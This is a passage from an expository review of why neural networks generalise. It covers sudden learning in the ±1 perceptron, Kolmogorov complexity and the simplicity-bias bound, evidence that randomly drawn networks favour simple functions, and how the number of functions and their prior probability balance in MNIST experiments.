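The entropy s(ε) is the logarithm of the number of functions with error ε, divided by the number of weights. Physicists call −α ln(1 − ε) an energy, and it measures the penalty on error ε from the training data. The expected number of survivors at a given error grows exponentially with N if the bracket is positive there, and shrinks towards zero if it is negative.

For large N, nearly all the expected survivors lie at the error where the bracket is largest. The target contributes one survivor at zero error, where the bracket is zero. If the bracket is positive at any other error, survivors with nonzero error vastly outnumber the target on average. If it is negative at every other error, the target is almost certainly the only survivor.

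Haussler and colleagues proved that as N grows with α fixed, the probability that some consistent function has an error noticeably above ε\* goes to zero, where ε\* is the largest error at which the bracket equals zero. This guarantee covers any learner that picks a consistent function. Adding data increases α, which steepens the energy curve and lowers ε\*. The shape of s(ε) determines whether ε\* falls smoothly or jumps. An entropy curve with two peaks can produce two jumps, one for each large group of functions that the data eliminate.

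### Sudden learning in the ±1 perceptron

The linear classifier whose N weights are all +1 or −1, known as the ±1 perceptron, shows such a jump. A perceptron with error ε differs from the target in a fraction p = sin²(πε/2) of its weights, and there are C(N, pN) such perceptrons, so for large N

s(ε) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The table follows the competition for N = 1,000 weights. The last column is the large-N limit.

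| Examples per weight, α | Error where most expected bad survivors lie | Expected number of bad survivors | Largest error of any consistent function (bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33% | 10^68 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 10^35 | 43% |
| 1.4 | 27% | 2 × 10^6 | 32% |
| 1.5 | none expected | 4 × 10^-7 | 0% |

The bound drops from 32% at α = 1.4 to zero at α = 1.5 without passing through the small errors in between. The threshold of 1.448N examples is the point at which the bracket just touches zero, at an error of about 25%.

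The jump happens because very few functions are close to the target. With 1,000 weights, changing a single weight gives an error of 2%. A function with low error is more likely to fit the training data than one with high error, but there are so few low-error functions that a modest amount of data removes them all. At α = 1.2, the bracket is negative for errors between zero and about 12%, so almost certainly no function in that range fits the data. The other functions that still fit have errors in a band above this range, and once more data removes them, only the target remains.

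The bound guarantees only that learning is complete by α = 1.448. Haussler and colleagues warn that a jump in a bound does not necessarily mean a jump in the actual error, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, raises the same doubt. A calculation by the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, puts the jump at α = 1.245 for a learner that picks a random perceptron consistent with the training data. Haussler and colleagues report that exhaustive computer enumeration for up to 32 weights agreed with this picture.

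The replica method was not rigorous, but Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that its formulas are correct for a broad family of models that includes this one. Their proof confirms the sudden drop, which they place at about 1.249 examples per weight.

The two thresholds differ because the average number of bad survivors can be very different from the typical number. If one training set in a million leaves 10^12 bad survivors and all the others leave none, the average is a million. Similar perceptrons tend to survive together, which produces this kind of imbalance. At α = 1.4, the average number of bad survivors for 1,000 weights is about two million, yet for large N a typical training set leaves none. The threshold can't fall below 1, because N weights hold N bits of information and each label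 supplies at most one bit.

Below the threshold, the training data do not show which consistent perceptron is the right one. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes exponentially many solutions in this range, and the target differs from the others only in its lower error on new inputs. This describes typical solutions, but some algorithms find rare ones with different properties. Above the threshold, the data determine the answer, but computing it may still be hard. Barbier and colleagues analysed a fast algorithm called approximate message passing and found that in some models it performs worse than the data would allow.

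The jump also depends on the target being in the class. Haussler and colleagues excluded the target and asked how well the learner could then approach the best remaining perceptron. When that perceptron's error was above about 1.2%, their bound declined smoothly instead of jumping.

Even with the target available, the same class can learn one target suddenly and another gradually. Haussler and colleagues considered conjunctions that can only require answers to be yes, such as "the second and fifth answers are yes". Suppose there are 1,000 answers and the target gives the label 1 to everything. A conjunction with i requirements is right on a fraction 2^(−i) of inputs, so after m examples the expected number of wrong survivors is

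Σ C(1000, i) 2^(−im) = (1 + 2^(−m))^1000 − 1, summed over i from 1 to 1,000

This is about 1.7 after ten examples and 0.001 after twenty. The Occam bound, which ignores how the functions' errors are distributed, would require about a thousand examples. But if the target gives every input the label 0, conjunctions with many requirements are nearly always right, so ruling them out takes many more examples. The error bound then falls gradually, with no jump.

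### Why flexible networks need unequal weights

All the successes above come from classes that leave out most functions. The ±1 perceptron has 2^N functions and cannot fit random labels on more than about 0.83N examples, according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*. The image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues, however, fitted random labels on 50,000 photographs with ten possible labels each. If such a network can express every labelling of those photographs, its class has at least 10^50,000 functions. The Occam bound on its error is then at least 2.3, which gives no information because an error can't exceed 1.

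One could restrict the class of functions the learner chooses from. Mingard and colleagues did this for functions on 128 inputs by setting a cap on complexity, which they estimated with a compression measure, and discarding every function above it. A uniform learner trained on 100 of the inputs did best when the cap equalled the complexity of the target. With a lower cap, it usually couldn't fit the training data. With a higher one, its error grew linearly with the cap, as the Occam bound would suggest. Choosing the best cap requires knowing the target's complexity in advance, and engineers who train large networks don't impose one.

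The alternative is to keep every function and give them unequal weights. Let P(f) be the prior over functions, and suppose the learner samples from the posterior. Before training, bad functions have a total probability of at most 1, and on average the examples reduce this to at most (1 − ε)^m. The posterior divides by P(S), the total prior probability of all consistent functions, which is at least the prior probability of the target. Therefore

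expected posterior probability of bad functions ≤ (1 − ε)^m / P(target)

Here 1/P(target) replaces the size of the class. For ε = 0.1 and m = 200, the right-hand side is again about 2 × 10^29 if all 2^128 functions have equal probability. If the prior gives the target a probability of 2^(−20), the right-hand side is below 0.001, as it was for the class of a million functions, even though the network can still express all 2^128 functions.

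Mingard and colleagues use a related bound, in which the error is at most roughly ln(1/P(S))/m, where P(S) is the probability that randomly drawn parameters fit all m training labels. This probability includes every function consistent with the training data, not just the target, so a network can do well even if it rarely expresses the exact target. P(S) can be extremely small and still give a useful bound. With 10,000 examples, a probability of e^(−500), or about 10^(−217), gives a bound of about 5%. If all functions with two possible labels are equally likely, the probability of fitting 10,000 different examples is 2^(−10,000), and the bound is 69%, which is worse than guessing.

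## Why networks favour simple functions, and how many complex ones there are

The probabilities of all functions sum to one, so the prior of a network that can express 2^128 functions can favour only a tiny fraction of them. Networks with random parameters mostly favour functions with short descriptions.

### Measuring the complexity of a function

A function's labels, listed in a fixed order, form a string of bits. For a function of seven yes/no inputs, the string has 128 bits, one for each combination of inputs. The function's complexity, K(f), is the Kolmogorov complexity of this string, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output 128 zeros, or the labels of the function that returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If the labels are chosen by coin flips, there is usually no program much shorter than one that contains the whole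 string.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, recall the invariance theorem, which limits this dependence. For any two languages that can express every computation, the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, a program that runs one language inside the other. It hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but an interpreter can easily be longer than 128 bits, so for small problems the choice of language can change which functions count as simple. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers this dependence the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory of induction, which bases its prior on program length, because one could choose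 a language to fit any notion of simplicity on finite data.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose there were one, 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the string, only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being above a million. A compression program can only give an upper limit on K, because a shorter description may exist. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but ordinary compressors shrink them no more than they shrink random digits.

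Most experiments use a stand-in based on the Lempel-Ziv compression method of 1976, which splits a string from left to right into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. Dingle and colleagues average the number of words in the string and in its reverse, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For strings of only 0s or only 1s, the complexity is the logarithm alone, so a constant function with 128 labels has a complexity of 7. The alternating string 0101… of the same length has three words (0, 1 and the rest, which only repeats the pattern), so its complexity is 21.

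The result depends on the order of the inputs, which is not a property of the function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used numerical order and judged the effect of this choice negligible for simple orders.

They also used the critical sample ratio, which does not depend on the order in which the inputs are listed. When each input is a list of yes/no answers, the ratio is the fraction of inputs whose label changes if some single answer is flipped. For images, it is the fraction that have a differently labelled image within a fixed distance. A function with a short description can still have a high ratio. For example, parity, which is whether the number of yes answers is odd, has a very short description but a ratio of 1, the highest possible.

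### Nearly all functions are complex

Simple functions are rare because there are few short programs. At most 2^K functions have complexity K. Among the 2^128 functions of seven answers, at most one in 134 million has a complexity of 100 bits or less, and at most one in 10^23 has 50 bits or less. Every function still needs a program, so most have a complexity close to 128 bits. As a rule of thumb, each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions.

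This count is closely related to the entropic factor. Suppose the target is simple and there are 64 test inputs. One way to describe a function that fits the training data is to describe the target and then list the test inputs where the two differ. There are 2,016 ways to make two errors, so the list takes about 11 bits, compared with about 61 bits for 32 errors, which can be made in 1.8 × 10^18 ways. Most functions with 32 errors have no description much shorter than this, because there are too few short programs for all of them. When the target is simple, functions with low test error are therefore fairly simple, while the far more numerous functions near 50% error are mostly complex.

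### The coding theorem and the simplicity-bias bound

Ray Solomonoff asked in the 1960s what a computer would print if its program were a series of coin flips. Assume that no valid program is the beginning of another, so the computer knows where each one ends. A particular program of l bits then comes up with probability 2^(−l). An output x has a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)) from its shortest program alone. Leonid Levin later proved that all the longer programs together add at most a constant factor:

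2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

where c is the same for all outputs. This is the coding theorem. It implies that ten extra bits of complexity make an output roughly a thousand times less probable.

Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result that covers any fixed procedure for turning random inputs into outputs. They did so because a neural network is not a general-purpose computer, and its parameters are not a program in the usual sense. For a network, the inputs are the parameters and the outputs are functions.

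The argument turns a high probability into a short description. Someone who knows the architecture could in principle try every parameter setting at some finite precision, list all the resulting functions with their probabilities, and give shorter codewords to the more probable ones. A standard code gives a function of probability P(f) a codeword of about 1 + log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A function that appears once in 1,000 draws therefore has a codeword of about 11 bits. The full description also includes the architecture, but if that is simple it adds little, so a highly probable function cannot be complex. With a computable stand-in for K, Dingle and colleagues arrive at the simplicity-bias bound:

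P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and on the stand-in, but not on f. The sign ≲ means the bound is approximate, because it assumes without proof that the stand-in can replace K. Dingle and colleagues also require that there be many possible outputs and many more inputs than outputs, that the procedure be nonlinear, and that most outputs not be pseudorandom in the way the digits of π are.

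The bound has been tested on systems as different as RNA folding and a financial trading model. For RNA molecules 55 letters long, more than half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes, and the most probable shapes are simple. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* reports that later researchers found the same pattern in protein structures and finite-state machines.

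Dingle and colleagues also built a counterexample. They multiplied 32-bit inputs by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, and replaced each number in the result with 0 or 1 according to its sign. Some outputs were far more probable than others, but an output's probability was unrelated to its simplicity. Describing the matrix takes about 1,024 bits, much more than any 32-bit output, so the argument from short codewords fails. When they instead built the matrix by repeatedly shifting one simple row, simple outputs became more probable.

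Neural networks resemble the simple matrix more than the random one. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that a short program can read a list of parameters and evaluate the network on every input. When each input consists of n yes/no values, the program's length grows only logarithmically with n, while a typical function takes 2^n bits to describe.

The bound shows only that if a network is strongly biased, it is biased towards simple functions, as Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. It does not prove that networks are biased, since a network that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy it.

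### Why simple functions fill more of the parameter space

A simple function usually constrains few of the parameters. If the parameters take up 1,000 bits and a function fixes 20 of them, the other 980 can be anything, so the function fills 2^(−20) of the parameter space. A function that fixes 100 bits fills only 2^(−100).

Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* gives an example small enough to count completely. Your mood, happy or sad, depends on the moods of Alice and Bob, and their moods each depend on Carol's and Dan's. There are 16 possible rules for how one mood depends on two others. There are therefore 16^3 = 4,096 ways to choose one rule each for you, Alice and Bob, but only 16 ways your mood can depend on Carol's and Dan's.

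| How your mood depends on Carol and Dan | Number of such functions | Combinations for each | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always happy, or always sad | 2 | 680 | 16.6% |
| Happy in one or in three of the four cases | 8 | 216 | 5.3% |
| Happy in two of the four cases | 6 | 168 | 4.1% |

If all functions were equally probable, each would have a probability of 6.25%. "Always happy" is so common mainly because your own rule may ignore Alice and Bob. Their rules can then be anything, which accounts for 256 of the 680 combinations. With two more layers of friends, the probability of "always happy" rises to 31%.

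Parts of a neural network can become irrelevant in the same way. If the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can have any values without changing the network's output.

A perceptron shows how extra conditions on the weights make a function less likely. Suppose its input is seven binary digits and it has no threshold, so the label is 1 if the weighted sum of the digits is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. The perceptron labels every input 0 if all seven weights are negative, which has a probability of 1/128. To give the label 1 to 0000001 and nothing else, it needs a positive last weight and six negative ones. The last weight must also be the smallest in size, or some input with two 1s would get the label 1 as well. This extra condition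 holds one time in seven, so the probability falls to 1/896.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that complex functions typically need more such conditions. They conjecture, but have not proved, that more complex conditions generally mean less parameter volume.

### Evidence from randomly drawn networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior by drawing parameters at random and counting how often each function appeared. Their network had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one output, and it could express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. If these were all equally probable, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about 10^(−19). But many functions appeared repeatedly, and the most frequent ones all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The same pattern held for the critical sample ratio and for the size of the shortest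 logical formula found for each function.

They then ranked the functions from most to least probable. The probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

which has no adjustable constants. The formula gives the most probable function a probability of about 1.1%. Over all 2^128 functions, it implies a range of about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws say little about functions with probabilities below one in ten billion.

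Counting functions this way doesn't work for images, because the same labelling almost never appears twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, a model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width. They used the labellings that a four-layer convolutional network gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under 250 random draws of its parameters. The more probable labellings had lower critical sample ratios.

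*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2019) proves a version of the bias for wide ReLU networks, in terms of how many bits of an n-bit input must be flipped to change its label. For a random network and large n, the nearest input with a different label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away. If the bits are flipped in random order, the number needed grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations.

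| Function on 10,000-bit inputs | Flips to the nearest different label | Random flips until the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random ReLU network | at least 13 | about 3,300 |
| Drawn uniformly from all functions | 1 | 2 |

Flipping one of n bits changes the network's output by about 1/√n of its typical size, so many flips must add up before the output changes sign. The proof uses the infinite-width limit, but experiments with finite networks matched the constant in the predicted distance to the nearest input with a different label to within 1.5%. For networks of tanh units, this distance grows with n in the same way, but it can be much smaller when there are many layers.

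Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved, again in the infinite-width limit, that adding ReLU layers makes random networks favour functions with unequal numbers of 0s and 1s among their labels. Such functions are simple in a weak sense, because listing the inputs with the rarer label takes few bits. Unequal labels are only part of the bias. Among functions with equally many 0s and 1s, a perceptron most often expressed those that copied one of the seven answers.

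Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, show the same bias towards simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-2 random parameters and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or word fragments). The sequences were relatively easy to compress, although the model had not been trained on any text. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a comparison of transformers with simpler networks, reports that other researchers, also in 2026, could construct noisy datasets on which the bias was strong enough to stop transformers from learning the true function.

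### Simple functions that random networks almost never express

The simplicity-bias bound implies that complex functions are improbable, but not that simple ones are probable. Parity is the standard example of a simple function that is improbable. Flipping any input bit changes its label, whereas changing the label given by a typical random network takes many flips, so De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of parity is exponentially small in the number of bits.

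Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied transformers of fixed size with random parameters. They proved that, for all sufficiently long inputs, such a transformer almost surely has some strings on which no single bit flip changes the label. Parity has no such strings, so the parameter settings that express it at every length have zero volume. The same is true of FIRST, whose label is simply the first bit of the string, because flipping that bit always changes the label.

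FIRST is one of the simplest functions, and copying one answer was among the functions the perceptron favoured most. The two results differ partly because of string length. The theorem concerns arbitrarily long strings and requires the transformer to separate the two labels by a fixed margin, so it doesn't rule out a transformer that computes FIRST on short strings. It also allows MAJORITY, which labels a string by whether it has more 1s than 0s. MAJORITY has exponentially many strings whose label no single bit flip can change. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learned MAJORITY reliably, and they conjecture that it fills a positive volume.

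Improbable simple functions are also common in other systems. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of them as a signature of simplicity bias. Their total probability is limited, so they don't contradict the idea that simple functions fill large volumes. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, which are rare.

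For example, the three-unit network for the eight-input problem can express parity because it gives all three digits exactly the same weight. Randomly drawn parameters rarely come close to such a regular pattern when there are many digits. Most random parameter settings therefore give functions near the bound, even though many functions lie far below it.

### Architectures without the bias

Teney and colleagues tested how far the preference for simple functions depends on a network's design. They drew random parameters for networks with two numerical inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. The more rapidly the picture varied, the more complex they considered the function. They measured this variation with Fourier analysis, which breaks a picture into waves of different frequencies, and checked the results with polynomials and Lempel-Ziv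 compression.

Almost all ReLU networks produced simple pictures, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units produced much more complex pictures as depth and weight size increased. Pakman and colleagues mention that the bias towards simple functions also weakens in a "chaotic" regime. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed networks of all kinds towards simple functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention layers do, increased complexity. Making the layers wider had no effect.

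Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, using sine units with fixed input weights. With random parameters, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it did not generalise.

A bias towards simple functions can also be wrong for the task. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the sum of several integers leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. Smaller values of M make the label change more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network generalised well for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fitted the training data perfectly and failed on new inputs. Some networks with units other than ReLUs solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier that shifted the bias towards complex functions.

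The simplicity bias seems to be a property of popular designs, not of neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs and residual connections became popular partly because they suit real data, where simple patterns are common.

### When the count and the preference cancel

A simple function can be far more probable than any single complex one, while complex functions as a group are still more probable because there are so many of them. To compare the groups, multiply the number of functions at complexity K by the probability of each. If the number is 2^K and the probability is proportional to 2^(−αK), then

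total probability at complexity K ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

For α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. For α = 0.9, the total is proportional to 2^(0.1K), so it grows by a factor of 2^10, about a thousand, with every extra 100 bits of complexity.

The table applies this to an idealised network with 10,000 possible inputs, two labels and 2^K functions at each complexity K from 0 to 10,000 bits. The target has a complexity of 20 bits. The earlier bound on the posterior probability of functions with an error above ε is (1 − ε)^m / P(target). The last column gives the number of examples m at which this bound falls below 1 for ε = 0.1.

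| α | Change in total probability per extra 100 bits | Prior probability of the target | Examples until the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all functions equal) | × 10^30 | 10^(−3011) | 66,000 |
| 0.9 | × 1,024 | 10^(−308) | 6,700 |
| 1 | none | 10^(−10) | 220 |
| 1.1 | ÷ 1,024 | 2 × 10^(−8) | 170 |

If α falls from 1 to 0.9, the guarantee requires about thirty times as many examples, even though each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one. Raising α from 1 to 1.1 reduces that number by only about fifty. Even with α = 1, a function drawn at random from the prior is rarely simple, because 99% of the probability belongs to functions with complexity above 100 bits.

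In several systems, the cancellation is close to exact. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that for a perceptron with n yes/no variables and no threshold, the number of possible inputs labelled 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. For example, if there are two variables and their weights have sizes 1 and 2, the four combinations of signs give 0, 1, 2 and 3 inputs with the label 1, each with probability 1/4. The same happens for other sizes and for more variables. With seven variables, only one function labels no input 1, seven functions label exactly one input 1, and many more label about half of the inputs 1. Each of these groups has a total probability of 1/128, so a function in a large group gets a small share on average.

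The ranking formula of Valle Pérez and colleagues has the same property. For every k, the functions between ranks 2^k and 2^(k+1) have a total probability of about 1/128, although each group is twice as large as the one before. If we describe each function by its rank in binary, this corresponds to α = 1.

Fink's layered machines also approach α = 1 as they become deeper, if we describe a function by giving the number of its labels that are 1 and then specifying which function with that many 1s it is. But with still more layers, the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches one half.

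These systems measure complexity in different ways, so their agreement doesn't establish that α is 1 for K itself. The constant a in the simplicity-bias bound can't settle the question either, because its value depends on the scale used to estimate complexity. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs by the largest estimated complexity, and they found values from 0.13 to 0.60 in four of their systems. These values would suggest that complex outputs are overwhelmingly favoured if the number of outputs doubled with each unit of estimated complexity, but it doesn't necessarily do so. A small value may simply mean that the number of outputs grows slowly on that scale.

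Musat found an exact link between K and the size of a network's weights, but it concerns the best parameter settings for a function, not the volume of settings that express it. He studied transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. The smallest total weight with which such a network can express a function grows as K/log₂ K, in units of the smallest nonzero weight. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, this is about 50,000 units. Penalising large weights therefore favours simple functions if training finds the best possible solution. Based on preliminary calculations, Musat thinks that drawing weights from a normal distribution is unlikely to reproduce a prior of 2^(−K) over functions.

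## How the count and the simplicity prior balance

How often a learner ends up at a given test error depends on how many functions have that error and how probable they are on average. Multiplying the two gives the balance formula:

P(ε|S) = ρ(ε) × ⟨P(f|S)⟩_ε

Here S is the training set, ρ(ε) is the entropic factor, and the angle brackets denote the average posterior probability of the functions that fit S and have test error ε. The formula requires no assumptions about neural networks, because the number of functions times their average probability is always their total probability. It also holds for a network trained with SGD if we replace the posterior probability of each function f with the probability that SGD finds f.

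With two labels and 100 test inputs, one function makes no errors and 100 functions make exactly one. The perfect function is more likely than all the one-error functions together only if it is more than 100 times as probable as their average. Going from k errors to k + 1 multiplies the number of functions by (100 − k)/(k + 1), which is about 50 for the second error, 33 for the third and 8 for the eleventh. About 10^29 functions make 50 errors. Low error is more likely than high error only if the average probability per function falls faster than the number of functions rises.

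### How steeply the probability must fall

Suppose each additional error divides a function's probability by the same factor r. The total probability of all functions with k errors is then proportional to C(n, k) r^(−k). These terms sum to (1 + 1/r)^n over all k, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, as if the learner got each input wrong independently with probability 1/(1 + r).

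| Factor r per additional error | Average test error | Probability of the perfect function (100 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 × 10^-31 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.5 × 10^-18 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.007% |
| 52 | 1.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |

If each additional error makes a function 10 times less probable, the function with no errors is 10^50 times as probable as any particular function with 50 errors, but the learner still gets nine inputs wrong on average.

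The row for r = 52 corresponds to an error probability of 0.0188 on each input. This is the average test error of the networks that Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained with SGD to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. If errors were independent and equally likely on all 100 test images, the probabilities would be as follows.

| Errors | Number of functions | Probability of each | Total probability |
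|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0029 | 29% |
| 2 | 4,950 | 5.5 × 10^-5 | 27% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1.1 × 10^-6 | 17% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 2.0 × 10^-8 | 8% |

The perfect function is 52 times as probable as any other single function. The learner still makes at least one error 85% of the time, and one error is the most common result.

A larger test set widens the gap between the most probable function and the typical result. With 10,000 images and the same error probability, the perfect function is still the most probable, but its probability is only about 4 × 10^-83, and the learner makes about 188 errors. For the perfect function to be more probable than all the one-error functions together, r would have to exceed 10,000.

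### A prior that cancels the count

The first example starts from a posterior without deriving it, so the second starts from a prior and adds training data. There are 128 possible inputs, and a function can disagree with the target on any number of them from 0 to 128. Each of these 129 numbers has the same total prior probability, shared evenly among the functions with that number of disagreements. The target then has a prior probability of 1/129. Each of the 128 functions with one disagreement has 1/(129 × 128), and each function with 64 disagreements has about 3 × 10^-40.

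Before training, this prior is no better than guessing, because a function drawn from it disagrees with the target on 64 inputs on average. The learner then sees 64 of the inputs with their true labels. A function fits this training data only if all its disagreements fall on unseen inputs. Half of the functions with one disagreement fit, as do about a quarter of those with two and about an eighth of those with three. All the groups started with equal probability, so these fractions determine their posterior probabilities.

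| Errors on the 64 unseen inputs | Consistent functions | Posterior probability | Same group, uniform learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5 × 10^-20 |
| 1 | 64 | 25% | 3 × 10^-18 |
| 2 | 2,016 | 12% | 1 × 10^-16 |
| 3 | 41,664 | 6% | 2 × 10^-15 |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^-13 | 10% |

The average number of errors on the unseen half is 64/66, or slightly less than one, compared with 32 for the uniform learner. In the balance formula, the first error raises the count 64-fold but lowers the probability of each function 128-fold. Each of the next few errors also lowers the probability by about twice the factor by which it raises the count.

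The 66 comes from Laplace's rule of succession. The prior is equivalent to choosing an error rate uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then getting each input wrong independently at that rate. After m correct inputs and no errors, the rule gives a probability of 1/(m + 2) that the next input is wrong. Here m is 64, so each unseen input is wrong with probability 1/66.

This success is partly built in, because the prior is centred on the target and so favours the right answer before the learner sees any data. If the target were unrelated to the function at the centre, about half of the training labels would disagree with that function, and the learner's predictions for unseen inputs would be no better than chance.

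A preference for simple functions can provide a similar advantage without naming the target, as long as the target is simple. Describing a function as the target with k exceptions takes about log₂ C(128, k) bits to list the exceptions and about seven more to state k. The prior in the example gives each function a probability of 2 to the power of minus this total, so it is a simplicity prior in a language where describing the target takes no bits.

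In an ordinary description language, the target takes some bits to describe, and the prior also gives weight to other simple functions and to their variants that differ on a few inputs. If the target takes 20 bits, about a million other functions may be at least as simple. If each of them disagrees with the target on about half of the inputs, each training example eliminates about half of those remaining, and only a few are left after 20 examples. Variants of the target with one or two exceptions are harder to eliminate, because few examples contradict them.

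The cancellation is sensitive to the strength of the preference for simplicity. If each bit used to list exceptions lowers the probability by a factor of 2^0.9 instead of 2, the expected number of errors on the unseen half rises from about one to about two. With a factor of 2^0.5, it rises to about 19. Even then, the target is almost 10^19 times as probable as any particular function with 64 disagreements.

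### The error spectrum on handwritten digits

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated both parts of the balance formula for a real task, classifying 100 MNIST test images as even or odd digits. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on 10,000 images. The count is known exactly, but the average posterior is much harder to estimate because a typical consistent function has a probability of around 10^-30 or less and would never turn up in a random sample.

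The researchers therefore constructed the functions themselves. They started with the true test labels and flipped the labels of randomly chosen images, making 20 functions for each number of errors. They then used a Gaussian process, the model that matches random networks of infinite width, to estimate the probability of each complete labelling and the probability P(S) of the training labels alone. Dividing the first by the second gives the posterior. Neither probability has an exact formula, so they used a standard approximation, expectation propagation.

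The average logarithm of the posterior fell almost linearly as the number of errors increased, so each additional error divided the typical probability by roughly the same factor. The fall was steep enough that, even after multiplication by the count ρ(ε), most of the probability lay at low error, although most functions have an error near 50%. Functions with low error also tended to be simpler, as measured by the critical sample ratio.

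Independent errors would explain the straight line. If the network gets image i wrong with probability p_i, flipping that image's label multiplies the function's probability by p_i/(1 − p_i). When the images to flip are chosen at random, each flip changes the log probability by the same amount on average, even if some images are much harder than others. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues checked for independence by multiplying the probabilities for single images. The products closely matched how often whole functions appeared in the random samples, although this test covers only functions probable enough to appear.

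The images' error probabilities varied over many orders of magnitude, and a few hard images accounted for most of the errors. In the idealised example the most probable function made no errors, but on this test set it made one. If errors are independent, this happens when the network gets one image wrong more often than right. The perfect function was noticeably more probable on a second set of 100 test images.

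The uneven difficulty also makes the averages unreliable. Of the 4,950 functions with two errors, only one gets exactly the two hardest images wrong, and it may be far more probable than the rest. A sample of 20 will almost certainly miss it. Averaging logarithms gives such outliers even less weight than the ordinary average, which is the one the balance formula needs. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues report that their estimated probabilities for all error levels add up to about 0.1 instead of 1. They also found that expectation propagation tends to underestimate probabilities, though it does better at comparing them. A missing factor of ten is small next to the 29 orders of magnitude over which the count varies, so the steep fall seems secure, but the exact probabilities of one or two errors remain uncertain.

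For trained networks, the evidence covers only functions with low error. SGD finds high-error functions too rarely for anyone to measure their frequencies, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues could only conjecture that the same exponential fall continues at high error.

#### More data, and worse data

More training data makes the probability fall more steeply. The researchers trained the same network with Adam, a variant of SGD, on training sets of four sizes. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the idealised model, which assumes equally hard images and independent errors, to the measured averages.

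| Training images | Measured average test error | Implied factor r per error | Most common number of errors in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.65% | 14 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 3.33% | 29 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2.20% | 44 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 0.89% | 111 | 0 |

There are 100 times as many functions with one test error as with none, and r exceeds 100 only when the training set has 20,000 images. As the training set grew, fewer functions accounted for most of the probability.

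Wrong labels have the opposite effect. When the researchers replaced 20% or 50% of the training labels with random ones, the posterior fell more slowly as error rose. It fell too slowly to offset the greater number of functions with larger errors, so those functions dominated. In one test with 20% random labels, functions sampled from the posterior had an average error of 5.8%, compared with 1.6% for clean labels. The network's prior was the same in both cases. A function that fits the random labels must be more complex than the true rule, and there are more functions at higher complexity.

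### Weakening the simplicity prior on purpose

The digit experiment shows that the posterior favours low error, but it doesn't prove that a preference for simplicity is the cause. Testing this would require changing the preference and seeing whether generalisation changes too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually couldn't do this, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible.

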